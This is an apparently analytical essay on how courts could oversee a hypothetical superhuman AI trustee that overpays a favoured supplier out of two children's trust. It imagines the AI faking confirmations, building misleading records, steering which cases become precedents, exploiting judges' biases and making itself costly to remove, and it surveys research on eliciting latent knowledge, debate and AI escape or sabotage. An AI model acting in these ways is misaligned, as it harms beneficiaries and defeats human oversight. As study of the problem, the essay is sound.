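Even a perfect audit of this kind would miss the overpayments in the siblings' trust, because the invoices and payments are real. To catch them, the auditor has to ask what the same computing would have cost elsewhere.

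### Records that the trustee does not control

Some of the evidence has to come from someone other than the trustee, because forged vouchers defeat an audit. The simplest arrangement is separate custody, in which a bank holds the siblings' money and shares, the AI sends instructions, and the bank keeps its own record of every payment. The AI could still write a false entry in its ledger, but it would not match the bank's record.

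Bernard Madoff's fraud shows what can happen when nobody checks a manager's records against an independent source. His investment firm managed clients' money, held it and reported on it, and for years he sent out statements of trades that had never happened. The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2009 that a simple enquiry to an outside party could have exposed him. In 2006 Madoff had given investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that should have held the shares. He expected them to check it and catch him, but they did not follow it up.

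Auditors also write to banks, customers and suppliers to confirm the entries in the books. This works only if the reply comes directly from an honest outsider. The siblings' computing supplier would confirm an inflated invoice. Its other customers would be better witnesses, since they could report what they pay and have no reason to protect the AI. An AI that can imitate voices and write convincing emails could also fake a reply, so the auditor should use contact details she found herself.

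Separate custody could slow down the trading that makes the AI worth appointing if the bank has to approve each instruction. To limit the delay, the bank could let ordinary trades through at once and hold only large payments and payments to new payees for approval. Its records would still show only that $8 million went to the supplier, without the reason for the payment.

A tamper-evident log addresses a different problem, a trustee that rewrites old records once it knows what a court wants to see. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint completely, and it should be practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the AI trustee alters entry 500, the fingerprint stored in entry 501 no longer matches, and correcting entry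 501 breaks the link to entry 502.

The AI could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the AI sends the fingerprint to the bank, the court and the family's lawyer every evening, a comparison would reveal any later change to earlier entries. The recipients should also compare copies with one another, in case the AI keeps two versions of the log.

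Such a log would have helped in *Cobell*, where officials deleted and shredded records for decades, though someone would also have needed to keep the records themselves. The log proves that nobody changed an entry after a certain date, but not that the entry was true when the AI wrote it or that the AI recorded everything that happened. If the AI recorded in the first year that it chose the supplier for reliability, a perfect log would preserve that explanation for the judge whether or not it was true.

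The cryptography may not be safe from a superhuman trustee either. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a method for signing digital records that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours to find and cost about $100,000. HAWK was not in use, and the attack does not break the hash functions that these logs rely on. But a trustee that found a weakness in those hash functions would have no reason to publish it. The bank could guard against this by keeping a full copy of each day's entries as well as the fingerprint. The copy takes up more space, but comparing it with the trustee's records doesn't require trusting any cryptography.

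### A guard that can affect the cameras

Every repair so far relies on outside evidence of what happened, such as a bank statement or a price quote. A capable enough trustee might be able to influence that evidence too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that Paul Christiano founded, described this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

The report describes an imaginary AI that runs SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The AI controls so many locks, sensors and machines that no person can follow its plans, so its developers approve a plan if the camera footage it would produce shows the diamond in its place. A plan could produce that footage by protecting the diamond, or by letting a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The developers would see the same image either way, but the AI may have worked out that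 the diamond would be stolen in the second case.

More cameras make the trick harder but not impossible, so the report considers how to get the AI to reveal what it knows. The developers could train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal workings and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates what the AI knows into plain language, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The training cannot distinguish them because they give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. Their answers differ only when someone has fooled the cameras, which is when the developers need the answer. The report describes a series of training methods meant to favour the honest translator, and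 a situation in which each could fail.

In the siblings' trust, the diamond corresponds to the fund's real value, and the footage to whatever the family and the court can inspect. An AI trained to produce accounts that satisfy auditors might learn to keep honest accounts, or it might learn to produce accounts that pass whether or not they are true. The family and the court couldn't tell which from years of clean audits.

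In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but no proposal solved the problem. Researchers have since made progress on easier versions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They then looked for the right answer using probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates true from false, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes.

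Fabien Roger and colleagues built tests closer to SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Every measurement in these tests indicates success, and a detector has to decide whether the success was real. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the tests but still made many mistakes. ARC has turned to looking for mathematical explanations of how a model normally produces good results, so that it could flag a good result with an unusual cause.

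There still appears to be no general solution. The experiments also used models far weaker than today's, and the researchers already knew the right answers, which a court examining a superhuman trustee would not. Probes could still help the auditor decide where to look. If one flagged the computing contract, the auditor could ask rival suppliers for quotes, and the judge could assess those quotes without trusting the probe.

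## Deciding whether the trustee broke the trust

Suppose the siblings' lawyer has proved that the AI pays $8 million a year for computing that other suppliers sell for $3 million. A judge must still decide whether this was a breach of trust. Courts usually leave trustees room to make choices that a judge would not have made, which is sensible when the trustee is a person but riskier when it is much cleverer than the judge.

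### How courts review a trustee's decision

In *Gisborne v Gisborne* (1877), a man's will gave his trustees "uncontrollable authority" to decide how much of the trust's income to spend on his mentally ill wife. She had some income of her own, which the trustees wanted to use before the trust's. The House of Lords refused to interfere, holding that a court could not control such a discretion unless the trustees acted in bad faith.

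Modern American law gives trustees a little less freedom. Under the Uniform Trust Code, even a trustee with "absolute" discretion must act in good faith and in keeping with the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' interests. A judge can therefore stop a decision that is dishonest, serves a purpose other than the trust's, or is so unreasonable that no sensible trustee could have made it, but must leave all other decisions to the trustee.

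Courts can also look at how a trustee reached its decision. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), a road accident had left a man with serious head injuries, and his wife, who managed his affairs, put his £1.2 million compensation into a trust. Her professional advisers had overlooked inheritance tax. She asked the courts to undo the trust because she had not taken the tax into account. The UK Supreme Court held that a court can undo a decision for poor deliberation only if the deliberation was itself a breach of duty, and that a person who reasonably relies on apparently competent advice commits no breach. (It undid the trust anyway, on the separate ground that she had made a serious mistake.)

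Judges assess a trustee's prudence by what the trustee knew at the time, not by how things turned out. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), Georgina Nestle had inherited a family fund that the bank had managed for more than 60 years. It was worth about £269,000, and she argued that competent management would have made it worth over £1 million. The Court of Appeal found that the bank had misunderstood its investment powers and failed to review the portfolio regularly. She still lost, because she could not prove that a prudent trustee would have done better.

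This restraint makes sense because judges are not investors, bad luck looks like bad judgment in hindsight, and few careful people would serve as trustees if a court could replace every decision with its own. The case for restraint gets stronger as the trustee becomes more capable. If the AI earns twice what a human trustee would, a judge who overrules its investment decisions will usually be wrong. But the same gap in ability makes it hard for the judge to recognise when the AI is wrong or disloyal.

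The siblings' AI could satisfy each of these tests on paper. To show good faith, it could write a memo before signing the contract that weighs price against reliability. To show that it considered everything relevant, it could list 40 considerations, including the cheaper quotes. To show prudence, it could hire respected engineers to estimate what an hour without computing would cost a fund that trades all day, and then rely on their honest answer. Nobody would have asked the engineers whether avoiding that hour was worth $5 million a year. Human trustees also build up favourable files, but this takes them time, and they sometimes send a careless email that contradicts the file, which the AI might never do.

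A trustee can also ask a judge to approve a decision in advance, which English lawyers call a blessing. The judge checks that the trustee has the power to do what it proposes, honestly thinks it right, has no conflict of interest that affects the decision, and has reached a view that a reasonable trustee could hold. The judge does not ask whether it is the best decision. Beneficiaries can rarely complain about an approved decision afterwards, unless the trustee withheld material facts.

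The AI could use this procedure to get a court order approving an overpayment. It would choose when to ask, frame the question and supply most of the evidence. If it had already persuaded whoever represents the children, nobody would argue the other side. Its plans for the supplier would be a material fact, so leaving them out would undermine the order, but only if someone found out about them.

### Stretching the word "benefit"

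Many trust instruments let the trustee spend money for a child's "benefit", and English judges have read the word broadly. In *Pilkington v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1964), the House of Lords took it to cover any use of money that improves the beneficiary's material situation. In *Re Clore's Settlement Trusts* (1966), a judge let trustees give some of a rich young man's fund to charity, because the gift would relieve him of a moral obligation he felt. But in *X v A* (2005), another judge refused to let trustees make a far larger charitable gift on the same ground.

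The AI could justify paying a computing supplier a premium through a series of small, plausible steps. A secure fund benefits the children, and the fund needs reliable computing to be secure. A growing supplier is more reliable than a struggling one, and the premium helps the supplier grow, so the premium benefits the children. If this argument were accepted, the trustee could spend the children's money on a goal it already had.

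The siblings' lawyer could reply with *Cowan v Scargill* (1985). Trustees appointed by the mineworkers' union wanted the coal industry's pension fund to stop investing abroad and in industries that competed with coal, arguing that a healthy coal industry would benefit the pensioners. The judge held that "benefit" normally means financial benefit and thought the connection too remote, since even a very large fund could barely affect the national economy. The AI could answer that $5 million a year makes a real difference to one supplier. It might be right, but the judge would be hearing from the AI itself how much the payments mattered to the supplier.

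A worse possibility is an argument that nobody can follow. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, some so far beyond human comprehension that people never notice them.

A judge who cannot refute an argument may still reject it because the result looks wrong. Computers lack this defence because they run whatever code they receive. A judge who often used it would be hard to exploit, but would also reject an honest trustee's argument if it was correct and unfamiliar. An honest superhuman trustee might have many such arguments.

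### Choosing which disputes reach judgment

A trustee can influence the law by choosing which cases to fight. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides litigants into "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car crash, and "repeat players", such as the insurance company that handles thousands of crashes. Both care about winning the current case, but a repeat player also cares about the rule the court will apply to later ones, so it settles cases likely to produce a bad rule for it and fights those likely to produce a good one.

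Suppose copies of the siblings' AI run 50 other trusts with similar computing contracts, and a ruling that the premium is a breach would cost the AI $2 million in each. The siblings have a 42% chance of winning $30 million, so a trial is worth an average of $12.6 million to them. Losing would cost the AI $130 million across all the trusts, so a trial would cost it an average of $54.6 million. Both sides would therefore prefer to settle for the full $30 million.

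Another family sues over a similar contract, but its evidence is so poor that it has only a 10% chance of winning. The AI refuses to settle, goes to trial and probably wins. If it does, the next judge to consider such a contract will find a published decision in the trustee's favour and no record of the siblings' $30 million. The precedents could all be correct on their facts and still give a misleading picture of the law.

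Galanter called his argument speculative. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues later examined almost 6,000 decisions of American state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970 and found that stronger parties did better than weaker ones, but only by about five percentage points. The study could not count the cases that stronger parties had settled. A superhuman trustee would probably gain more than an insurance company does from settling the cases it expects to lose, because it could predict them more accurately.

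Beneficiaries could have repeat players on their side too, such as an attorney general, or an association that brings cases for many families and turns down settlements that would prevent a useful ruling. Courts commonly have to approve settlements that bind children, so a judge would see the siblings' deal. If the law also required trustees to publish such settlements, other families' lawyers would learn that the AI had paid in full to avoid a judgment.

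### Rules that spare the judge the question

Some rules of trust law let a judge decide a case without assessing the trustee's reasoning. In *Keech v Sandford*, the trustee had to give up a lease he took after the landlord refused to renew it for the child beneficiary. The Lord Chancellor required this without finding that the trustee had cheated, because he worried that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could keep them. A trustee's skill at valuation or argument also doesn't help him under the no-further-inquiry rule.

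These rules do harm when they forbid a good deal. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a family trust held a minority stake in a badly run company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and one of the beneficiaries used information they had gained while acting for the trust to buy most of the other shares with their own money. They reorganised the company, making about £47,000 for the trust on its shares and about £75,000 for themselves. By three votes to two, the House of Lords made them hand over their profit, minus a generous payment for their work, although they had acted honestly and the trust was better off. A solicitor who knew that in advance might well not have tried to reorganise the company.

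The legal historian John Langbein argued in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005) that American law should let a trustee defend a conflicted deal by proving that it was in the beneficiaries' best interest. He traced the rule against this defense to a period when the Court of Chancery was so poor at finding facts that trustees could easily hide wrongdoing. He thought better records and court procedure had since removed the need for the rule. The trust scholar Melanie Leslie replied that beneficiaries are still poor at monitoring trustees and need a rule that deters wrongdoing.

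Langbein's history is a good argument for strictness with a superhuman trustee, because a court that cannot detect deception in the trustee's records and explanations is in the same position as the old Chancery. How strict to be depends on the size of the gains a ban would prevent. Suppose a bad deal costs the fund $5 million, a good one earns it $1 million, and courts catch and reverse 80% of the bad ones. A ban on all such deals is worthwhile only if more than half would have been bad. If courts catch only 10%, the ban is worthwhile once about 18% would have been bad. But a brilliant trustee might find better deals than a human would. If a good deal earned $5 million and courts still caught only 10% of the bad ones, the threshold would rise to about 53%.

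The ban on conflicts would not clearly cover the siblings' case, because the AI owns no shares in the supplier and takes no commission. Its interest is a goal, which a judge could not look up in a shareholder register. The judge would have to work out the AI's goals before applying the ban, but the ban is attractive mainly because judges can apply it without such inquiries. Legislators could instead list the parties an AI trustee may not deal with, using facts that anyone can check. For example, they could bar it from buying from its developer, from any company that supplies the computers it runs on, or from any company in which either has a stake. The AI could still favour a company that was not on the list.

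When a trustee makes a deal with a company in which it has an interest, the milder rule allows the deal but makes the trustee prove that it was fair. Moving the burden of proof helps when evidence is missing or evenly balanced, but it does much less against a trustee that can argue well for anything. Suppose half of such deals are fair, and the AI can make a convincing case for 95% of the fair ones and 90% of the unfair ones. A judge who has heard a convincing case should be only 51% confident that the deal was fair. It would be better to require evidence that would be hard to produce if the deal were unfair, such as contracts in which unconnected customers pay the same price for the same service.

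### Can a weaker judge choose between stronger advocates?

Where no simple rule applies, a court relies on each side to expose the faults in the other's case. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors in the same way. In *AI safety via debate*, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to disprove one part.

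The debaters can also narrow a large dispute to a small one. Suppose the AI trustee says its supplier is worth the premium because cheaper suppliers break down more often. The siblings' AI challenges that claim, and the trustee cites one rival's record. The two then disagree only about whether that rival had two failures last year or nine, which the judge can look up.

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge with limited time and one untrusted adviser can settle questions whose answers have a short proof that the judge can check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class is believed to be much larger than the first, and it includes working out who would win many complicated games. The result assumes that the judge always decides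 the last small question correctly, but the judge could not look up the answer if the siblings' debate ended with whether reliability was worth $5 million a year to two children.

The first large experiments on debate were encouraging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped both human and AI judges much more than a single adviser did. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate.

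The judges in that experiment lacked information that the debaters could supply with verified quotations. A judge facing a superhuman trustee might have every document and still not understand them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the weaker judge answer alone.

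In another test, the single adviser chose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser chose the right answer or the wrong one. A court is in much the same position when it hears an unopposed request to approve a trustee's decision.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and rated the players with Elo scores. In chess, which uses the same system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that the overseer would succeed 9.4% of the time at stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis, 10.0% at finding sabotage in computer code, 13.5% at the party game Mafia,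 and 51.7% at judging a debate, where tossing a coin would succeed 50% of the time.

These figures already assume the best use of intermediate overseers, with each AI checking one slightly stronger than itself, and they fall further as the gap widens. A more hopeful finding was that debates worked better with more capable judges, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at persuading the judge. These results all come from models that are now old, playing simplified games, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

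Newer experiments with human judges have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in five versions of a test about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or the single adviser. The table shows the share of judges who were right before and after hearing the arguments or, for Khan and colleagues, without and with help.

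| Judges | One AI adviser | Two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

In the newer experiment, debate clearly helped people and a single adviser did not, but 42% of people still chose the wrong answer after the debate. A confidence-weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate added nothing, which is awkward for appeal courts and juries, which normally decide cases by discussion.

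The debaters in that experiment did not try to exploit the judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a debater does. Its 369 participants judged debates between AIs about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon, or padding its speeches. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used a trick.

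Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the difference could be due to the stories themselves. If speaking order does matter, it would favour a trustee that brings its own request for approval, because that trustee speaks first. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may only mean that careful people look at physical evidence, but a court could easily require judges to do so.

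Standard tricks, written for nobody in particular, produced the 8.6-point shift. A superhuman trustee could cause a larger one by designing its own tricks for the judge hearing the case.

The siblings would also need an advocate good enough for debate to work. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model. But a family whose AI was much weaker than the trustee would have something closer to a single adviser, because the judge would learn to ignore the weaker AI. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found something similar with AI judges when one model proposed answers to coding and logic problems and another criticised them. Criticism helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge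 checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it.

In the same experiments, one independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so omitting them would save courts money.

An opponent strong enough to challenge the trustee might also manipulate the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model soon learned to win over the judge with wrong answers. Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong largely prevented this, and the model's accuracy held up for much longer. But in early runs the critic learned that the judge favoured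 long criticisms, and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Courts already limit the length of written arguments, mostly to save time. They might need much tighter limits for superhuman advocates, which would make complicated breaches of trust harder to explain.

### When the judge is an AI

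A court could narrow the gap by using an AI to advise the judge or decide the case. In *The Use of AI-Based Technologies in Arbitrating Trust Disputes* (2023), the trust scholar Tritt argued that AI could usefully help a human arbitrator in a trust dispute but might not be suitable as the arbitrator, because these disputes involve unusual facts, complex issues and strong family feelings. That view was partly a judgment about the technology of the time. Experiments since then have tested how AI judges decide cases.

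Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had earlier run on 31 US federal judges. It was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model followed precedent closely. The human judges, by contrast, were somewhat influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

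An AI judge that follows precedent closely would be hard to sway with a touching account of a trustee's devotion to two children. But it would also be easier to predict, and the trustee may have spent years deciding which disputes became precedents. Trust law has open standards, such as good faith, partly so that a judge can stop conduct that follows every rule but is still wrong.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi was more pessimistic in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation changed with the wording of the question and the choice of model. For an honest litigant, that would add some luck to the outcome. But a superhuman trustee with access to the court's model could privately try thousands of versions of its argument and file the one that won. The court could respond by asking several models the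 question in many wordings and having a person look closely when the answers differ.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a committee marked several models' attempts at the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal tribunal. The models' answers were factually correct 72% of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was sound less than 40% of the time. The best models wrote judgments that could look professional to a non-expert. Current models are much more capable, so these scores are out of date, but a court that relied on an AI would still have to avoid judging the reasoning by how polished the writing is.

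An AI judge's accuracy is harder to measure when experts disagree about the right answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this problem using 15 appeals on which human judges had split. They had stronger and weaker AI advocates argue each side, and measured how much the AI judge's decision depended on which advocate had written the arguments. They argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion but must not let the better advocate win regardless of the merits. A court could run the same test before relying on a model. If swapping the advocates usually reversed the verdict, the siblings' case would depend on whether their AI argued better than the trustee.

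A court that wanted a second opinion from an AI judge would need a different model rather than another copy of the same one. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges deliberate after a debate. In panels of copies of one model, judges who were right but outvoted gave in 17% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outvoted changed their minds only 9% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11% and 28%, so discussion moved the panel towards the truth.

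### What a small program can check

In mathematics, a checker can be far less capable than the person or machine whose work it checks. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, applies the same principle to whole arguments. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms by fixed rules. The kernel could never have found the proof itself, but persuasion can't affect the result, because the kernel accepts a step only if it fits a rule.

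This already works for AI-written mathematics that few people could have produced. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Only five contestants solved the hardest of the three. A reader need not follow such a proof, but must confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A kernel would catch a sign error in the proof but not one in the statement, because it checks the proof only against the statement it is given.

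A court could demand this kind of proof for any duty someone can state exactly. For example, the trust instrument might forbid the fund from borrowing more than 10% of its value. The court could require the AI to prove that its trading program would always refuse an order that broke the limit, and a clerk could run the checker. The proof would show only that the conclusion followed from the figures supplied, so the figures would still have to come from records the AI did not control.

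The question "Was this for the children's benefit?" has no such formal statement, and any formal replacement gives the AI something else to exploit. If "benefit" meant the value of the fund when the younger child turned 25, the AI could refuse to pay for school. If it meant buying from the cheapest of three bidders, the AI could write a specification that only its favoured supplier could meet. Someone would also have to decide whether the formula captured what the settlor meant, which is the kind of question the formula was supposed to spare the judge.

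Factual claims that can't be proved mathematically can still be checked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts an AI's answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through, so the AI's eloquence matters much less. If a false claim had a 30% chance of surviving each of four independent checks, it would survive all four less than 1% of the time. The judge in the siblings' case could check the supplier's record of breakdowns, its rivals' records, the prices other customers pay, and an engineer's estimate of what a breakdown costs. The checks would not be independent if the AI had foreseen them all and chosen a supplier that would pass. And if the supplier was more reliable, the judge would still have to decide whether the extra reliability was worth $5 million a year to two children.

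## Removing the trustee and recovering losses

After finding that the computing contract was a breach of trust, a judge must still decide whether to remove the AI as trustee, and the siblings must still get their money back. Removal and recovery usually work with a human trustee because someone else can do the job about as well, and because the old trustee has assets and obeys court orders. None of these conditions is certain to hold with a superhuman trustee.

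### When a court removes a trustee

The leading case is the Privy Council's *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884). Jacob Letterstedt, a brewer in Cape Town, left most of his estate in trust for his daughter. He appointed three executors, one of them a company, the Board of Executors, and provided for inspectors to examine the brewery's accounts twice a year. The other two died within a few years, leaving the Board in sole charge. It managed part of the business through its own directors and chose inspectors from among its own people. After the daughter's side sued over its commissions, the Board agreed to refund £21,000, but its later accounts contained more excessive charges.

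The daughter failed to prove her accusation of fraud against the Board, but the judges still removed it and ordered the property transferred to new trustees. They wrote that in removing trustees "their main guide must be the welfare of the beneficiaries." Hostility between a trustee and a beneficiary was not enough to justify removal, but here the Board's overcharging had helped to cause the hostility. An Irish court likewise held in *Arnott v Arnott* (1924) that it could remove a trustee without proof of dishonesty or incompetence.

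The equivalent provision in the United States is section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code. According to Utah Code's *Removal of trustee*, the settlor, a co-trustee or a qualified beneficiary can ask the court to remove a trustee, and the court can also act on its own. The grounds include serious breach, persistent failure, conflict between co-trustees and unfitness. ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees* explains that unfitness can simply mean the trustee is the wrong person for the job.

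The Code also allows removal without fault. The version in the Maine Revised Statutes requires either a substantial change of circumstances or a request from all the qualified beneficiaries. The court must also find that removal best serves all the beneficiaries and does not conflict with a material purpose of the trust, and a suitable successor must be available. LexBlog (2017) contrasts this with the older common law, which typically required egregious conduct. But settlors can narrow these rules. Greenleaf Trust notes that in Michigan, a trust instrument can allow removal only for cause.

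Courts do suspend trustees. In 1999, a Hawaii judge temporarily removed trustees of the Bishop Estate, a huge charitable trust.

A court does not have to remove a trustee who commits a breach. Estates Gazette reports an English case in which the judge removed one trustee, whose relationship with the claimant had broken down, but kept another partly because of his expertise. Expertise would be a much stronger reason to keep the siblings' AI.

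### The trustee nobody can replace

Because the AI earns 12% a year and the best human successor would earn 6%, the siblings are slightly better off with the AI, even after its overpayments. The table also includes a third option, a rival AI that earns 11%.

| Trustee | Earnings | Diverted | Fund after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present AI | $12 million | $5 million | $107 million |
| Best human successor | $6 million | none | $106 million |
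| Rival AI | $11 million | none | $111 million |

If the only alternative is the human trustee, a judge who looks only at the siblings' welfare will keep the disloyal AI. Removing it would leave them better off only if it diverted more than $6 million a year. The AI's advantage grows as returns compound. If it overpaid by $5 million a year for six years, the fund would still hold about $157 million, compared with $142 million under the human.

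An AI that knew judges reasoned like this could take just under $6 million a year, and the children would gain almost nothing from having a brilliant trustee. If courts instead removed every trustee that committed a serious breach, whatever it earned, an AI that wanted to stay in office would have a reason to take nothing, and the fund would reach $112 million in the first year. But a judge who applied the strict rule after a breach would cost two particular children $1 million a year so that trustees of other children would behave. The Code permits either course, because it provides only that a court "may" remove a trustee. The version in the Illinois Statutes supports strictness slightly more, because when the ground is unfitness or persistent failure, the test is whether removal serves the purposes of the trust as well as the beneficiaries' interests.

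The $1 million advantage also depends on a trustee who is willing to divert $5 million not taking much more one day. A 1% annual chance of losing the whole fund would cancel out the advantage.

The availability of a rival AI reverses the decision, because replacing the trustee would now leave the siblings $4 million better off after a year. The most the trustee could divert before the siblings would gain by replacing it would fall from $6 million to $1 million. The rival only has to be nearly as good as the trustee, but it must be honest, or at least independent. If the rival would divert $3 million, the siblings would end up with $108 million under it, and the present trustee could take up to $4 million before replacing it would benefit them.

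### The handover

These figures assume that changing trustees costs nothing. Under the Code, a removed trustee must deliver the property promptly and protect it in the meantime. That is easy if a bank holds the shares, but if only the AI has the passwords, the successor may legally own property it cannot transfer.

When the founder of the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX died in 2018, the company said that he alone had known how to reach the coins of its customers, whom it owed about C$215 million. Investigators later found that most of the money was already gone, and the Ontario Securities Commission concluded in 2020 that he had lost much of it through fraudulent trading. A family could likewise spend over a year believing that a trust's money was only inaccessible, when it was in fact gone, before filing a lawsuit.

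A successor trustee might also receive the investments without the reasoning behind them. Some investments need constant adjustment, and a trustee who doesn't understand them may have to sell at a loss. The AI's developer might claim its methods as trade secrets, and even full documentation might be too complicated for a human to use.

Contracts can further raise the cost of replacing a trustee. A lender might insist on immediate repayment if the trustee changes, perhaps because it trusts only the AI to manage the debt. Company directors have used similar clauses to protect themselves. In *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy* (2013), a Delaware judge held that directors had probably breached their duty of loyalty by failing to neutralise a clause that let lenders demand repayment if shareholders replaced the board. If replacing the siblings' AI cost $10 million in this way, the rival's $4 million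 annual advantage would take two and a half years to cover it. A statute could make contract terms that penalise a change of trustee unenforceable against the trust, though some lenders would then charge more.

The AI could also do harm between the first sign of a lawsuit and the judge's order, for example by signing a ten-year contract in seconds. If it were suspended early, a human caretaker would earn about $1 million less than the AI over 60 days. Even ignoring the overpayments that suspension would stop, suspending it is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the AI would otherwise put $20 million out of reach. Courts can freeze assets without warning the defendant, but a trustee that predicts people well might infer from a change in how the mother writes to it that an application is coming. It would be safer if the bank automatically held long-term commitments and payments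 to new recipients as soon as anyone filed for removal.

### When an agent has reason to accept being stopped

Even a loyal AI might object to being removed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent that wants to benefit a person has reason to let that person switch it off. The agent can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The agent is unsure how much the person would value the action, but the person knows.

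Suppose the AI is considering a deal that will either gain the family $10 million or lose it $10 million, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is good. Acting at once is worth $2 million on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the AI waits for a decision from someone who always judges correctly, the deal goes ahead only if it is good. Waiting is therefore worth $6 million on average, so the AI should want that person to have an off switch.

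If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting falls to

$6 million − e × $10 million

which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. For an AI that is 99% sure the deal is good, e has to be below 1%. In this example, then, the AI has reason to wait only if the person is wrong less often than the AI expects to be wrong itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A superhuman trustee might see a judge in much the same way.

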